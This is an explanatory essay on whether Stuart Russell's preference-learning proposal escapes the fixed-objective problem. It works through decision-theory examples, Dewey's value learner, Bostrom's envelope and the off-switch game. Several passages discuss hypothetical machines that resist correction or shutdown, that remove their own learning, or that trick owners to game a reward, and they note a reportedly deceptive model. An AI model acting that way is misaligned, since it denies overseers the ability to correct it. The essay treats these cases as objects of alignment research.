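# Is an AI that learns human preferences still optimising a fixed objective?

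## Fixed objectives and the proposal to learn preferences instead

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading textbook on artificial intelligence, argues that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes that a machine should instead learn what people want by watching what they do, and should remain unsure of what they want while it learns. The circularity objection is that "do what people want" is also a fixed objective, so Russell has brought back what he set out to replace. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a fixed objective is and what was wrong with having one.

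### Utilities and probabilities

Both sides use the vocabulary of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A *utility function* assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers more. Researchers usually call it a reward function when the numbers arrive step by step, like points in a game. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can multiply the utility of each possible result by the probability of that result and add up the products. The sum is the action's *expected utility*, and on the usual theory a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

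A household robot finds a chipped mug on the kitchen counter and can either throw it away or leave it. The robot doesn't know whether its owner treasures the mug. Suppose that throwing it away has a utility of −50 if the owner treasures it and +10 if not, because the kitchen is then tidier, while leaving it has a utility of 0 either way. Suppose also that the robot's *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, gives a 20% chance that the owner treasures the mug. Throwing it away then has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 10 = −2, so the robot leaves it, even though the owner probably doesn't treasure it.

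Over the next week the owner drinks from other cups every morning. An owner who treasured the mug would do that with probability 0.3, say, and an indifferent owner with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, the probability that the owner treasures the mug falls from 20% to about 8%. The revised probabilities are called the *posterior*. Throwing the mug away now comes out at about +5.4, so the robot bins it. The robot's choice reversed because its estimate of the owner's tastes changed, even though the tastes themselves and the robot's instructions stayed the same all week.

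Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the ideas behind this arithmetic to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take their ends as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld proposed weighting the value of outcomes by their probability, and Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with utility as the measure of value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the twentieth century. They showed that if an agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, for instance), one can always view the agent as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Describing an agent as optimising something is therefore not very informative, even when the description is meant as a criticism.

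### The standard model and King Midas

The founders of AI research borrowed this account of rationality for their machines. Russell calls the result the *standard model*, in which people specify an objective and the machine takes it as known and works out how to achieve it. For example, a route planner minimises a cost function, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a reward function. Few researchers defend the standard model as a doctrine. Russell is criticising their algorithms, nearly all of which need someone to supply the goal before they can run.

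His first complaint is that nobody can write the goal out in full. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he gave the example of a self-driving car whose passenger asks for the airport. The passenger may then hear that their child is in an emergency room, or sit in traffic until the last flight has left, and no longer want to go there. Someone who asks for coffee does not want it if getting it means emptying their bank account or walking 300 miles across a desert. A human assistant understands this without being told, but a machine built on the standard model has getting the coffee as its only objective.

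The second complaint is that a capable machine will achieve what people wrote down, including the parts they did not mean. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food, drink and family turned to gold too. Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, applies the phrase to badly thought-out prompts for advanced AI systems. The danger grows with the range of things the machine can affect. In an autumn 2026 interview, reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell contrasts the open world with a laboratory robot that can only roll to the lift, greet a visitor and bring the visitor back. Designers can foresee most of what such a robot might do, and they can reset it if they got the objective wrong. Russell compares a machine that is more intelligent than people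 and has the wrong objective to a chess opponent that people would lose to.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, accepts that it might, but argues that if people left something they value out of the objective, damage to that thing would not count against the machine's objective. Likewise, a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because being off would prevent it from achieving almost any objective.

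This argument seems right for an idealised optimiser, but real cases fit it less neatly. Russell often cites social media, where he says algorithms that maximise clicks have learned to change users so that their clicks are easier to predict. He has acknowledged that he has not seen the platforms' code, so this is more an inference about what such an algorithm would learn than an observation of one. The most prominent recent AI systems also fit the standard model poorly. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not optimise a fixed objective. Developers train them to imitate people, and he expects them to absorb human goals in the process and pursue those goals for themselves, which he thinks is worse than optimising a fixed objective.

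Russell identifies three faults in the standard model. The machine pursues a wrong objective. It has no reason to check whether the objective is right, because it treats the objective as a complete account of what people want. It also resists correction. A fair way to judge any alternative is by which of these faults it removes.

### The three principles

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed three principles for designers. The first is that the machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is that the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the third is that its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

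These are guidelines for researchers, far from anything an engineer could program directly, and they use several words in more than their everyday sense. "Preferences" here are preferences among what Russell calls lotteries over complete futures, meaning gambles over all the ways the world might go. A request for coffee gives only a little evidence about such preferences. The preferences also belong to particular people. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies to a critic that nobody he knows in the field expects to put a single universal set of human values into the machine. "Behaviour" includes choices, commands and requests, but also inaction and the artefacts and social structures that people have produced.

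The word "only" is also deliberate, because every other goal the machine has is supposed to follow from the first principle. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics include a separate rule that a robot should preserve itself. Russell considers such a rule unnecessary, since a machine under the first principle will maintain itself only as far as that benefits people.

### Learning from behaviour

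In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward function and the machine works out how to behave. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine observes behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. People make similar inferences all the time, mostly without noticing. An onlooker who sees someone withdraw cash from a machine concludes that the person wanted money. If the person then steps back and does it again, the onlooker begins to wonder, and on spotting a film camera decides that the person is an actor at work.

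The inference needs a *human model*, an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. In the mug example, the human model was the pair of numbers 0.3 and 0.9. Those numbers could easily be wrong, because many people never drink from a mug they treasure for fear of breaking it. A robot that missed this would grow steadily more confident that it should throw away a keepsake. Russell makes the same point with a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might well conclude that the player preferred to lose.

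In inverse reinforcement learning on its own, the machine only observes the human. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell developed a model in which the machine also acts. They first called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and it is now known as an *assistance game*. A game, in this technical sense, is any situation in which the choices of two or more agents affect one another. The players here are a human and a robot. They share one reward function, which the robot has to maximise but only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over the reward functions the human might have, and revises it as they interact.

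Because the human knows the robot is there, they can teach it. The mug's owner might say that it belonged to a grandparent, or put it on a high shelf while the robot is watching. The robot can interpret the move to the shelf as a lesson, whereas a mere spectator would see only someone moving a mug.

A robot that plays this game well has reasons to do things that a standard-model machine would never do. It asks permission, since a plan that looks fine might damage something it has not yet learned that the human values. It tends to leave alone parts of the world whose value it does not know. Under certain assumptions, it also lets the human switch it off. The standard model is an extreme special case that applies in settings such as Go, where people can state the whole objective. Airline booking systems already use a similar approach in a very limited way when they ask whether a customer prefers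 the aisle or the window instead of assuming the answer.

### The circularity objection

The objection starts from the words "only objective" in the first principle. The machine's designers give it a single goal at the outset, the realisation of human preferences. It never revises that goal and learns only what the goal requires. So it is still optimising a fixed objective, and if fixed objectives are dangerous, this one should be too.

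If that works, it applies to much more than Russell's proposal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists four theses common in the field, one of which is that a system aligned to one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. According to the paper, most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who did his doctorate at Russell's centre in Berkeley, has published a version of this objection to assistance games, along with a reply. The objection is that an assisting machine eventually becomes equivalent to one that optimises a fixed reward. Shah replies that this is fine. People distrust fixed rewards because a correct one has to contain so much information that they expect to get it wrong, and an assisting machine has good reason to spend a long time collecting that information. His reply assumes there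 is no *misspecification*, meaning an error in what the designers built in, such as the range of reward functions the machine considers or its model of humans. He says nobody yet knows how to ensure this. The reply therefore defends the ideal version of the proposal but leaves open how a slightly faulty version would behave.

Russell gives parts of his answer in several places, most exactly in a passage of *If We Succeed*. He grants there that if a machine can never reduce its uncertainty about the objective, we can give it the average of the candidate objectives as a definite goal without changing what it does. But he denies that this is legitimate when the machine can still acquire evidence about the true objective. On this view, his model differs from the standard one in that the machine keeps getting information from people about their preferences while it runs.

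That is a claim about how the machine behaves, and it is compatible with the machine optimising something. In his 2024 talk, Russell says he has worked for over a decade on finding a mathematically defined problem such that people are guaranteed to be happy with the result, however well the machine solves it. Any such problem would itself be fixed, so Russell could hardly deny that the machine optimises something. When he says that fixed objectives do not work, he seems to mean objectives whose content people have written down and the machine takes as known, which is narrower than what his critics mean by the phrase.

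It is less clear how long the flow of information lasts. Russell was interviewed for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* in October 2026, just after OpenAI had scrapped a planned model that tests had shown to be deceptive. In InternetUA's account of the interview, he calls perfectly aligned machines an unattainable goal and thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as a one-off process after which people can leave the system to run on its own. A magazine profile, *AI and uncertainty*, quotes him as saying that the machine's uncertainty about human objectives "is permanent". Yet the second principle requires only that the machine be uncertain *initially*. A machine could satisfy that principle and still reach a point where no further evidence is worth gathering, and Russell's concession about averaging would then apply to it.

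## The objection, premise by premise

Shah and Russell both reply to the conclusion of the objection. Which step they reject is easier to see with the steps in order:

1. To learn a goal, a system must judge candidate goals by some standard.
2. Learning does not change that standard.
3. So the system maximises one fixed objective, the one its standard sets.
4. Machines that maximise a fixed objective have the faults of the standard model.
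5. So a machine that learns human preferences has those faults too.

Steps 3 and 5 are inferences, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny premise 1, 2 or 4, or show that "fixed objective" has a different meaning in step 3 than in premise 4.

Spizzirri (2025) makes a similar argument in *The Specification Trap*, grouping assistance games with hand-written reward functions and written codes of principle and arguing that they all optimise towards a "fixed formal value-object". Whether a learner has such an object depends on premises 1 and 2.

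### Why learning a goal needs a standard

The case for premise 1 starts from what counts as learning. In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen points out that not every change to a mind is learning. If cosmic rays rearranged someone's brain and happened to improve it, nobody would say the person had learned anything. Learning corrects errors, so a system that learns must represent both how things are and how they should be.

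For most goals this causes no trouble. AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing itself that a queen is worth more than a knight, but it would still give up its queen to win. Philosophers call the queen's value *instrumental*, because it serves a further goal, and the value of winning *final*, because it doesn't. AlphaZero's estimate of the queen's value depended on how much the queen helped it win, and no amount of chess could have given it a different final goal.

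Petersen then asks what it would take to learn a final goal. Suppose a machine revises its final goal because the goal fell short in some way. The machine must then have had a further standard for judging the goal. That standard was its real final goal, and the supposedly final goal was only a means to it. If the machine had no such standard, the change was arbitrary, and was no more a case of learning than a change caused by cosmic rays. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume, who held that beliefs can change people's aims only by bearing on other aims they already have.

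The same argument supports premise 2. A machine could also revise its standard, but only by using a further standard, and so on until it reaches one that it does not revise. Bostrom similarly argues that a reinforcement learner never acquires new final values, and only gets better at estimating what will earn it reward under an unchanged reward function.

### Dewey's value learner and Bostrom's envelope

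The computer scientist Daniel Dewey described a machine of this kind exactly in his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. *Value learning*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, quotes his proposal. Instead of giving an agent one utility function up front, the designers give it "a pool of possible utility functions" and a rule that assigns each of them a probability, given the agent's interaction history. A history here is the full record of what the agent has observed and done. If h stands for a complete history, from the moment someone switches the agent on to the end, its value is a probability-weighted sum:

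V(h) = P(U₁ | h) × U₁(h) + P(U₂ | h) × U₂(h) + …

P(U₁ | h) is the probability that U₁ is the right utility function, given the history h, and U₁(h) is how good h would be if U₁ were right. The agent takes the action with the highest expected V over the histories that action might lead to.

*Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the rule with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer's workplace or home. Suppose the drone thinks the customer is 60% likely to be at work, and a delivery scores 1 at the right place and 0 at the wrong one. Flying straight to the workplace has an expected score of 0.6. Suppose the drone can also phone first, which lowers the score by 0.05. In every history that includes the call, the drone finds out where the customer is and goes there, so phoning first scores 0.95 and the drone makes the call.

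The drone's probabilities change during the call, but the designers settled the rule that produces them before take-off, and that rule gives each complete history one set of weights. V therefore gives each complete history one fixed number, and the drone maximises the expected value of V from take-off to landing. If it instead averaged the two utility functions using its initial 60%, phoning would seem to lose 0.05 for no gain. So premise 2 and step 3 are true at least for Dewey's design, and both follow directly from the formula.

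The philosopher Nick Bostrom adapted Dewey's idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Petersen presents it, Bostrom's agent might be 3% confident that utility function U₁ is correct, 17% confident that U₂ is, and so on, and in the meantime it acts on the weighted average. Bostrom also makes explicit that the correct function is the one that meets a *value criterion*, an unchanging description supplied by the designers, such as "whatever this person prefers".

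Bostrom illustrates value learning with an envelope. Someone writes down a set of values and seals them inside, and the designers give an AI the final goal to "maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope". The AI cannot see the paper at first, but it can study the writer and guess what such a person would have written. As it learns more, its guesses change and it becomes more confident in some of them, but its final goal stays the same. Bostrom writes that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". One of the best-known writers on value learning therefore fully accepts premise 2, and he does not seem to think it weakens his position.

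He may well be right about that. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, compares the AI to a person who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. That person also has one aim throughout and learns only what that aim requires. It would be odd to object that such a helper is pursuing a fixed objective. Petersen adds that the AI would have little incentive to harm people while it was still guessing, since it would think the values in the envelope were fairly likely to forbid harm. That depends on the AI's prior, but an AI that knew a lot about people would probably make that guess.

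### Ends that start out vague

Petersen offers a way to resist his own regress argument. It comes from *specificationism*, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making an end more specific when it is too abstract to act on. For example, someone who sets out to have a good holiday or be a good parent spends much of their thinking on what would count as achieving that.

Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who starts out hoarding money and ends up spreading good cheer. We could say that Scrooge's final goal was wealth and he learned a better one, or that he wanted to be happy all along and discovered that money was a poor way to achieve it. Petersen sees no sharp line between the two descriptions and is willing to call the change learning under either. He takes the same view of the envelope AI and of inverse reinforcement learning.

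The same AI may be described either as having one fixed final goal or as continually learning new final goals. If both descriptions fit its behaviour equally well, whether that behaviour is dangerous cannot depend on which description a critic prefers.

Bostrom's remark leaves out one difference between the envelope and Scrooge. The words in the envelope are fixed before anyone starts guessing, whereas a vague end may have no such definite content. Petersen discusses Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between posts at Columbia and Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two jobs on ten objectives. Petersen imagines a version with only three. Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. If the Raiffas weight the objectives 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. If they weight them 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61.

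Petersen thinks there is a better and a worse answer here, since otherwise agonising over it would have little point. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the correct weights existed before the Raiffas began to deliberate. If they partly settled what they wanted by thinking it over, a machine helping them would have been doing more than discovering a fact about them. Researchers who build formal models usually assume this problem away. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, encodes the human's objective in a parameter θ and assumes that the human knows its value from the start.

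Choosing the best way to make a vague end specific still requires a standard. Petersen proposes overall coherence, which means fitting beliefs and aims together with as little conflict as possible while leaving all of them open to revision. For example, someone who sees a tiny flying elephant will distrust their eyes if they have just taken a hallucinogen, but may revise their views on elephants if they are visiting a secret genetic engineering laboratory. Petersen compares the procedure to planning the tables at a wedding, where the planner scores each pair of guests for how well they get on and then looks for the arrangement with the highest total.

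In his 2016 paper, Petersen argued that coherence could guide this reasoning while being "too formal to count as a goal itself". By 2020 he had conceded that one could call maximal coherence the agent's "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal". The wedding example suggests why he had to concede this, since however often the planner moves the guests, the planner is always maximising the same function, the total score.

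So premise 2 survives, but in Petersen's version the fixed goal is coherence, which has so little content that a critic who proved a machine had this goal would still know almost nothing about what the machine will do. Petersen accepts that no agent could pursue coherence for its own sake, because an agent needs other aims for coherence to organise. He also cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's observation that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering.

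### What "maximises" has to mean

Step 3 holds for Dewey's learner because V is part of the design, and an engineer building the learner would have to write V, or an approximation to it, into the program. Critics often want to make the broader claim that any machine that learns preferences is maximising some fixed objective, however it was built. That is also true, but only in the sense that everything maximises some fixed objective.

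Any machine can be described as maximising some function. Suppose a history of actions scores 1 if every action in it is one the machine would take in the circumstances, and 0 otherwise. The machine always scores 1, the maximum, so it maximises this function. The same is true of a dishwasher and of a robot that always lets its owner switch it off. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes in passing that expected utility "can trivially describe any behavior" when applied to whole trajectories or histories of actions.

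If step 3 claims no more than that, premise 4 is false, because dishwashers do not resist people who unplug them. The objection therefore needs a stricter reading of "maximises". *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reaches a similar view from the theory of rational choice, arguing that predicting what a utility maximiser will do usually requires a further assumption, such as a limit on the kinds of utility function it could have. The King Midas argument, for example, assumes that the objective leaves out things people care about.

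One way to make the claim stricter is to name the utility function before looking at the behaviour, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does. Its example function gives +1 for obtaining a piece of cheese and −1 otherwise. The paper uses such a function to build a family of predictions, one for each level of competence that an agent pursuing the cheese might have, and measures how well the best prediction matches the agent's behaviour. A policy that avoids the cheese as thoroughly as possible gets the same goal-directedness score as one that always obtains it, because the utility function predicts both equally well.

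The measure can't rule out contrived functions by itself, because a function that gives 1 for "whatever this machine does" would fit perfectly. But the function in "this robot maximises its owner's preferences" could fit badly, so if step 3 is read that way, it is a substantive claim about the robot. The claim is true of an ideal assistance-game robot by definition, but it may not be true of a particular system that people have trained.

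### Four senses of "fixed"

When Russell is careful, he rarely uses "fixed" alone. The abstract of *If We Succeed* refers to a "fixed, known objective". His lecture slides describe the standard model as machines that optimise an "exogenously specified objective", one that comes from outside the machine. In the introduction to its podcast interview with him, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours described the objective as definite, completely known and explicitly stated. In *AI and uncertainty*, he says that his approach removes the assumption of "a fixed objective that is perfectly known". Elsewhere he shortens this to "fixed objectives", which leaves him open to the objection.

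These phrases conflate at least four properties that an objective might have. It may be *unchanging*, so that the machine has the same objective for as long as it runs. It may be *known to the machine*, so that the machine could learn nothing more about what counts as success from anything it observes. It may be *written out by the designer* in words or code. And it may be *independent of the human*, so that it would be the same even if the people concerned wanted something different.

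A program that plays Go and the robot whose only objective is to get the coffee both have objectives with all four properties. Examples like these make premise 4 plausible, but they can't show which property causes the harm, because all four always occur together in them.

| What the machine maximises | Unchanging | Known to the machine | Written out by the designer | Independent of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
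| Winning at Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The values in a sealed envelope | Yes | No | Yes, on paper the machine hasn't seen | Yes, once someone seals the envelope |
| Whatever this person prefers | Yes, as a description | No | Only the description | No |

Step 3 depends only on the column headed "Unchanging". Russell's airport example, which involves a self-driving car, shows that knowing an instruction is unchanging tells us little about what the car will do. "Take the passenger to the airport" and "take the passenger wherever the passenger wants to go" could both stay the same for the car's whole life, but only the first would keep the car on the road to the airport after the passenger heard about a child in an emergency room.

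A description can be fixed while what it picks out varies. "Wherever the passenger wants to go" is a fixed description, but the place it picks out depends on the passenger. A designer who writes "the airport" has fixed the place as well. Russell seems to have this distinction in mind when he writes that our objectives "are in us, and not in the machines". He can accept that the description is in the machine, as long as the content is not.

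The formal definition of an assistance game shows the same division. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the shared reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and θ, which only the human observes. The form of the objective is fixed and explicit, but the robot does not know the value of θ, which represents what this person wants.

Even "unchanging" is a weaker requirement than it sounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences differ from one round to the next, but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins, so the preferences can't change in response to what happens in the game. The paper proves that when they can, there are fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help.

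The envelope is a better test of premise 4 than the Go program because its objective has only three of the four properties. Suppose King Midas writes "everything I touch shall turn to gold", seals the paper in an envelope and hands it to a machine that has to bring about whatever is written inside. The machine doesn't know what he wrote, so at first it has good reason to study him and ask questions. But it would learn most from opening the envelope. Once it has read the paper, it has nothing left to ask, and the things Midas touches start turning to gold. When he sits down to dinner and begs the machine to stop, it carries on because his pleas give it no new information about what is on the paper.

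So the machine's ignorance gave it a reason to ask questions but did not improve the objective it eventually acted on. Suppose instead that its goal is "whatever Midas wants". His pleas at dinner are then strong evidence about what it is supposed to maximise. This goal is as fixed as the one about the envelope, but its content depends on a living person who can change his mind, or discover that he never wanted what he asked for.

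This suggests that uncertainty is only part of Russell's answer. A machine that is uncertain about the wrong thing will investigate it and then pursue it. Russell also needs his first principle, which directs the machine to satisfy human preferences, and the objection attacks that principle.

### Circularity, regress or reduction

"Circularity" is not a very good name for the charge. A definition is circular if it relies on the term it is supposed to explain. "The machine's objective is to satisfy this person's preferences" explains the machine's objective in terms of preferences that exist apart from it. The definition would be circular if those preferences depended in turn on the machine, for instance if the person wanted whatever the machine was about to do.

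Petersen worries that his own proposal is circular. Beliefs help specify the final goal, while the final goal guides which beliefs the agent forms, and it is hard to say which ultimately determines the other. He thinks such cases are ordinary. For example, people who can't reach some grapes sometimes look for a ladder and sometimes decide they didn't want grapes, depending on everything else they believe and want.

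The argument for premises 1 and 2 is a regress, in which each goal needs a standard and each standard needs another. In Dewey's design, the regress soon stops at the rule the designers wrote. Writing that rule is hard. Petersen complains that Bostrom's version pushes much of the problem back a step, because someone now has to specify a value criterion in a way that lets a machine work out what satisfies it. That is a serious practical objection about whether anyone can write a good criterion, but it doesn't show that a machine with a good one would behave badly.

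The argument as a whole reduces the preference learner to a standard-model machine with an unusually indirect objective. This is correct for Dewey's agent if "standard-model machine" means anything that maximises the expected value of an unchanging function. But the reduction doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so the drone that maximises V still phones the customer. The objector needs premise 4 to turn the reduction into a criticism.

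### The three faults

Contrary to premise 4, a machine can have one of the standard model's faults without the others, so each fault needs its own definition and test.

A machine *pursues a wrong objective* if it acts on an objective that ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from the people it is supposed to serve. An unchanging objective is not necessarily wrong. If designers wrote out everything a person wanted, with no mistakes, the objective would have all four properties in the table, and it would become wrong only if the person later wanted something else. The standard model leads to wrong objectives because people who try to write out what they want nearly always leave something out.

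The open question for a learner is whether its designers are just as likely to make a mistake in either the value criterion or the rule that turns evidence into probabilities. The rule matters as much as the criterion because, in the formula for V, a criterion such as "whatever this person prefers" has an effect only through the probabilities P(U | h). A machine with an ideal criterion and a bad rule would therefore confidently maximise the wrong thing.

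Spizzirri thinks any unchanging standard will eventually go wrong, because capable machines alter the world in which people formed their ideas. His example is an assistant that must get users' consent, which at the time of training means their explicit approval. As the assistant becomes part of their lives, users start approving things out of a trust it has cultivated in them. Their explicit approval then no longer guarantees what people cared about when they asked for consent. Spizzirri calls the source of the problem "closure", which happens when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. He does not object to specifications themselves, since every moral framework and every human mind works through some.

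Spizzirri counts an assistance-game machine as closed, even though it looks open by that definition because it keeps updating on what people do. One reason is that it never revises the assumption that a person's values take the form of a utility function. He thinks this assumption is false and agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If he is right, the machine has a wrong objective however much it learns. But the fault would then come from the standard's assumption about people, and a standard that allowed for incomparable values might avoid it. Spizzirri doubts that this would help much, since the machine must still pick one action and so weigh the values against each other somehow.

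A machine *has no reason to ask* what people want if no answer would change what it does. Asking always takes at least a little time, so such a machine won't ask. The standard model leads to this because a machine that takes its objective as known gives one utility function a probability of 1 and every other a probability of 0. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by a number that reflects how well the evidence fits, and zero times anything is zero, so nothing people do or say changes the machine's probabilities.

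Here premise 4 is false as stated, because the sandwich drone maximises an unchanging function and still phones the customer. A machine loses its reason to ask when it knows its objective, and step 3 does not include that condition. An objector can still point out that the drone has no reason to phone a second time, and that a machine which has learned enough may never have a reason to ask again.

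A machine *resists correction* if it favours actions that make it harder for people to stop it or change it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives an example of how a machine that learns could do this. Its designers use labelled examples to adjust how it rates outcomes, and it always takes the action with the best result by its current ratings. It currently gives high ratings to a world full of cheap animatronic figures that imitate happy people. It predicts that more examples will lower those ratings, leading to fewer animatronics. Its current ratings therefore favour removing the part of itself that learns from examples, if it can.

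This machine's goal changes as it learns, and that change is why it resists. According to the objection, Russell's proposal lacks such a change. Bostrom calls the underlying motive *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection* that one can model a value learner either as a single agent with probabilities over values or as a series of agents. If each agent in the series has its own values, each has this reason to stop the next from taking over.

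Dewey's drone has no such reason. If it disabled its phone, its score would fall back to 0.6, so by its own unchanging standard it does better if people can tell it that it is wrong. For this kind of correction, premise 4 is nearly backwards, because the unchanging goal gives the machine a reason to accept new information.

*Superintelligence 21* draws a related contrast between reinforcement learners and value learners. Suppose an AI's owner keeps calling some of its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to value hearing the word, and would then gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else that it values, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable. One reader objected in the comments that saying the word also creates the positive examples, so the AI could validly learn from the training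 data to force the owner to say it. The reply was that saying the word makes something a training example but doesn't make it friendly. That reply works only if the AI's designers managed to build this distinction into it, and the reader doubted that they could.

Dewey's design also does nothing to encourage one kind of correction, a change to the criterion itself. Suppose the designers of a household robot realise that "whatever the owner prefers" was the wrong criterion because it left out the neighbours, and they want to replace it. The change gives the robot no new information about what the owner prefers. If the owner doesn't much care about the neighbours, a robot that maximises the owner's preferences will expect the new criterion to lead to worse results by the old one. It therefore has the same reason to prevent the change as Soares's machine had to stop learning.

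## When uncertainty about the objective makes a difference

A machine that is unsure what people want can still behave exactly as if someone had told it. Russell concedes this for cases where the machine cannot reduce its uncertainty, but his reply relies on the case where it can still collect evidence.

### How uncertainty averages out

Suppose a machine is considering candidate utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and nothing it does or observes can change those probabilities. Any plan leads to each possible outcome o with some probability P(o). If U₁ were correct, the plan's expected utility would be ΣP(o)U₁(o), where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. The machine doesn't know which candidate is correct, so it weights each of these sums by the probability of that candidate:

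p₁ × ΣP(o)U₁(o) + p₂ × ΣP(o)U₂(o) + …

P(o) is the same in every term, so we can regroup:

ΣP(o) × [p₁U₁(o) + p₂U₂(o) + …]

The bracket gives each outcome a single number, so it is itself a utility function, the average of the candidates. A machine that was given this average as its objective, and had no uncertainty about it, would rank every plan the same way, so the two machines would behave identically.

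*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this result as well known for Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step planning, but notes that it holds only if the agent cannot learn anything more about its reward function. In the proof, that assumption makes P(o) the same in every term. If an outcome can include evidence, such as the owner of a house saying "blue", that outcome is more likely under some candidates than under others, and the regrouping fails.

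### A robot that can ask

A robot has to redecorate a room while the owner is out. It assigns probability 0.6 to the owner wanting blue walls and 0.4 to the owner wanting yellow. Painting the walls the right colour is worth 10, and the wrong colour is worth −10. The robot could also wash the walls instead, which is worth 1 whichever colour the owner wants.

If the robot can't reach the owner, it can only compare averages. Blue averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, yellow averages −2 and washing averages 1. The robot therefore paints the room blue, with a 40% chance that the owner will hate it.

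Now suppose the robot can phone the owner, who will answer truthfully, but loses 1 point for doing so. Whichever colour the owner names, the robot will use it and score 10, so phoning first has an expected score of 9, and the robot does so.

A second robot treats the three averages as its known objective, so blue is worth 2, yellow −2 and washing 1. It never phones, because a call would lower its score by 1 without changing those values. If its designers added a reward for phoning, it would phone, but it would paint the room blue even if the answer was "yellow".

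The general rule is that, before any cost, free choice after an answer is never worth less than choice before it:

Σpᵢ × (best Uᵢ) ≥ best of (ΣpᵢUᵢ)

On the left, the machine learns which candidate is correct before choosing the best action for it, while on the right it must choose one action for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because a machine that has learned the answer can still do what it would have done without it. For the painter the two sides are 10 and 2, so it would accept a loss of up to 8 to learn the answer. Decision theorists call the difference between the two sides the *value of information*.

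Phoning the owner can be worthwhile even if the answer is sometimes wrong. If the owner names the right colour 90% of the time, phoning is worth 7. At 65% it is worth 2, the same as painting the room blue straight away. An answer the owner picks by tossing a coin has no value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a human who can switch the robot off: the human's decision is worth waiting for only if it depends on how good the robot's plan is.

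Whether the robot phones also depends on how confident it is. If it were 95% sure of blue, painting without asking would be worth 9, the same as phoning. Above 95%, it paints without asking.

All this assumes that the machine maximises expected utility, but a learner doesn't have to. On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Shah mentioned that a more conservative learner could maximise its worst-case reward instead. A painting robot that did this and had no phone would wash the walls, because washing scores at least 1, while painting them either colour might score −10. Uncertainty then changes the robot's behaviour even though it will get no new evidence.

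### The average that survives

In *Progress Report 2020*, a review of the first four years of his Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell (2020) gave his new model two key characteristics: it has no fixed, known objective, either at design time or inside the machine, and information about preferences flows from human to machine while the machine runs. Two years later, in *If We Succeed*, Russell described this flow of information as the primary difference between the new model and the old one.

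The averaging result supports that change of emphasis. The painter without a phone doesn't know its objective, so it has the first characteristic, but it acts exactly as the robot with the averages does. Uncertainty that nothing can reduce doesn't change what a machine does if it maximises expected utility.

Russell calls averaging "invalid" when the machine can acquire more evidence. That is correct if the average uses the machine's initial probabilities, but a different average still works. Let h be a complete history, including anything the owner says, and let P(h | U₁) be the probability of that history if U₁ is correct. The expected utility of a plan is now

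p₁ × ΣP(h | U₁)U₁(h) + p₂ × ΣP(h | U₂)U₂(h) + …

By Bayes' rule, p₁ × P(h | U₁) equals P(h) × P(U₁ | h). We can therefore regroup after all:

ΣP(h) × [P(U₁ | h)U₁(h) + P(U₂ | h)U₂(h) + …]

The bracket is V, the function that Dewey's value learner maximises. It is an average of the candidates, weighted by the probabilities the machine has at the end of the history instead of those it started with. For the painter, with a truthful owner, the two averages look like this:

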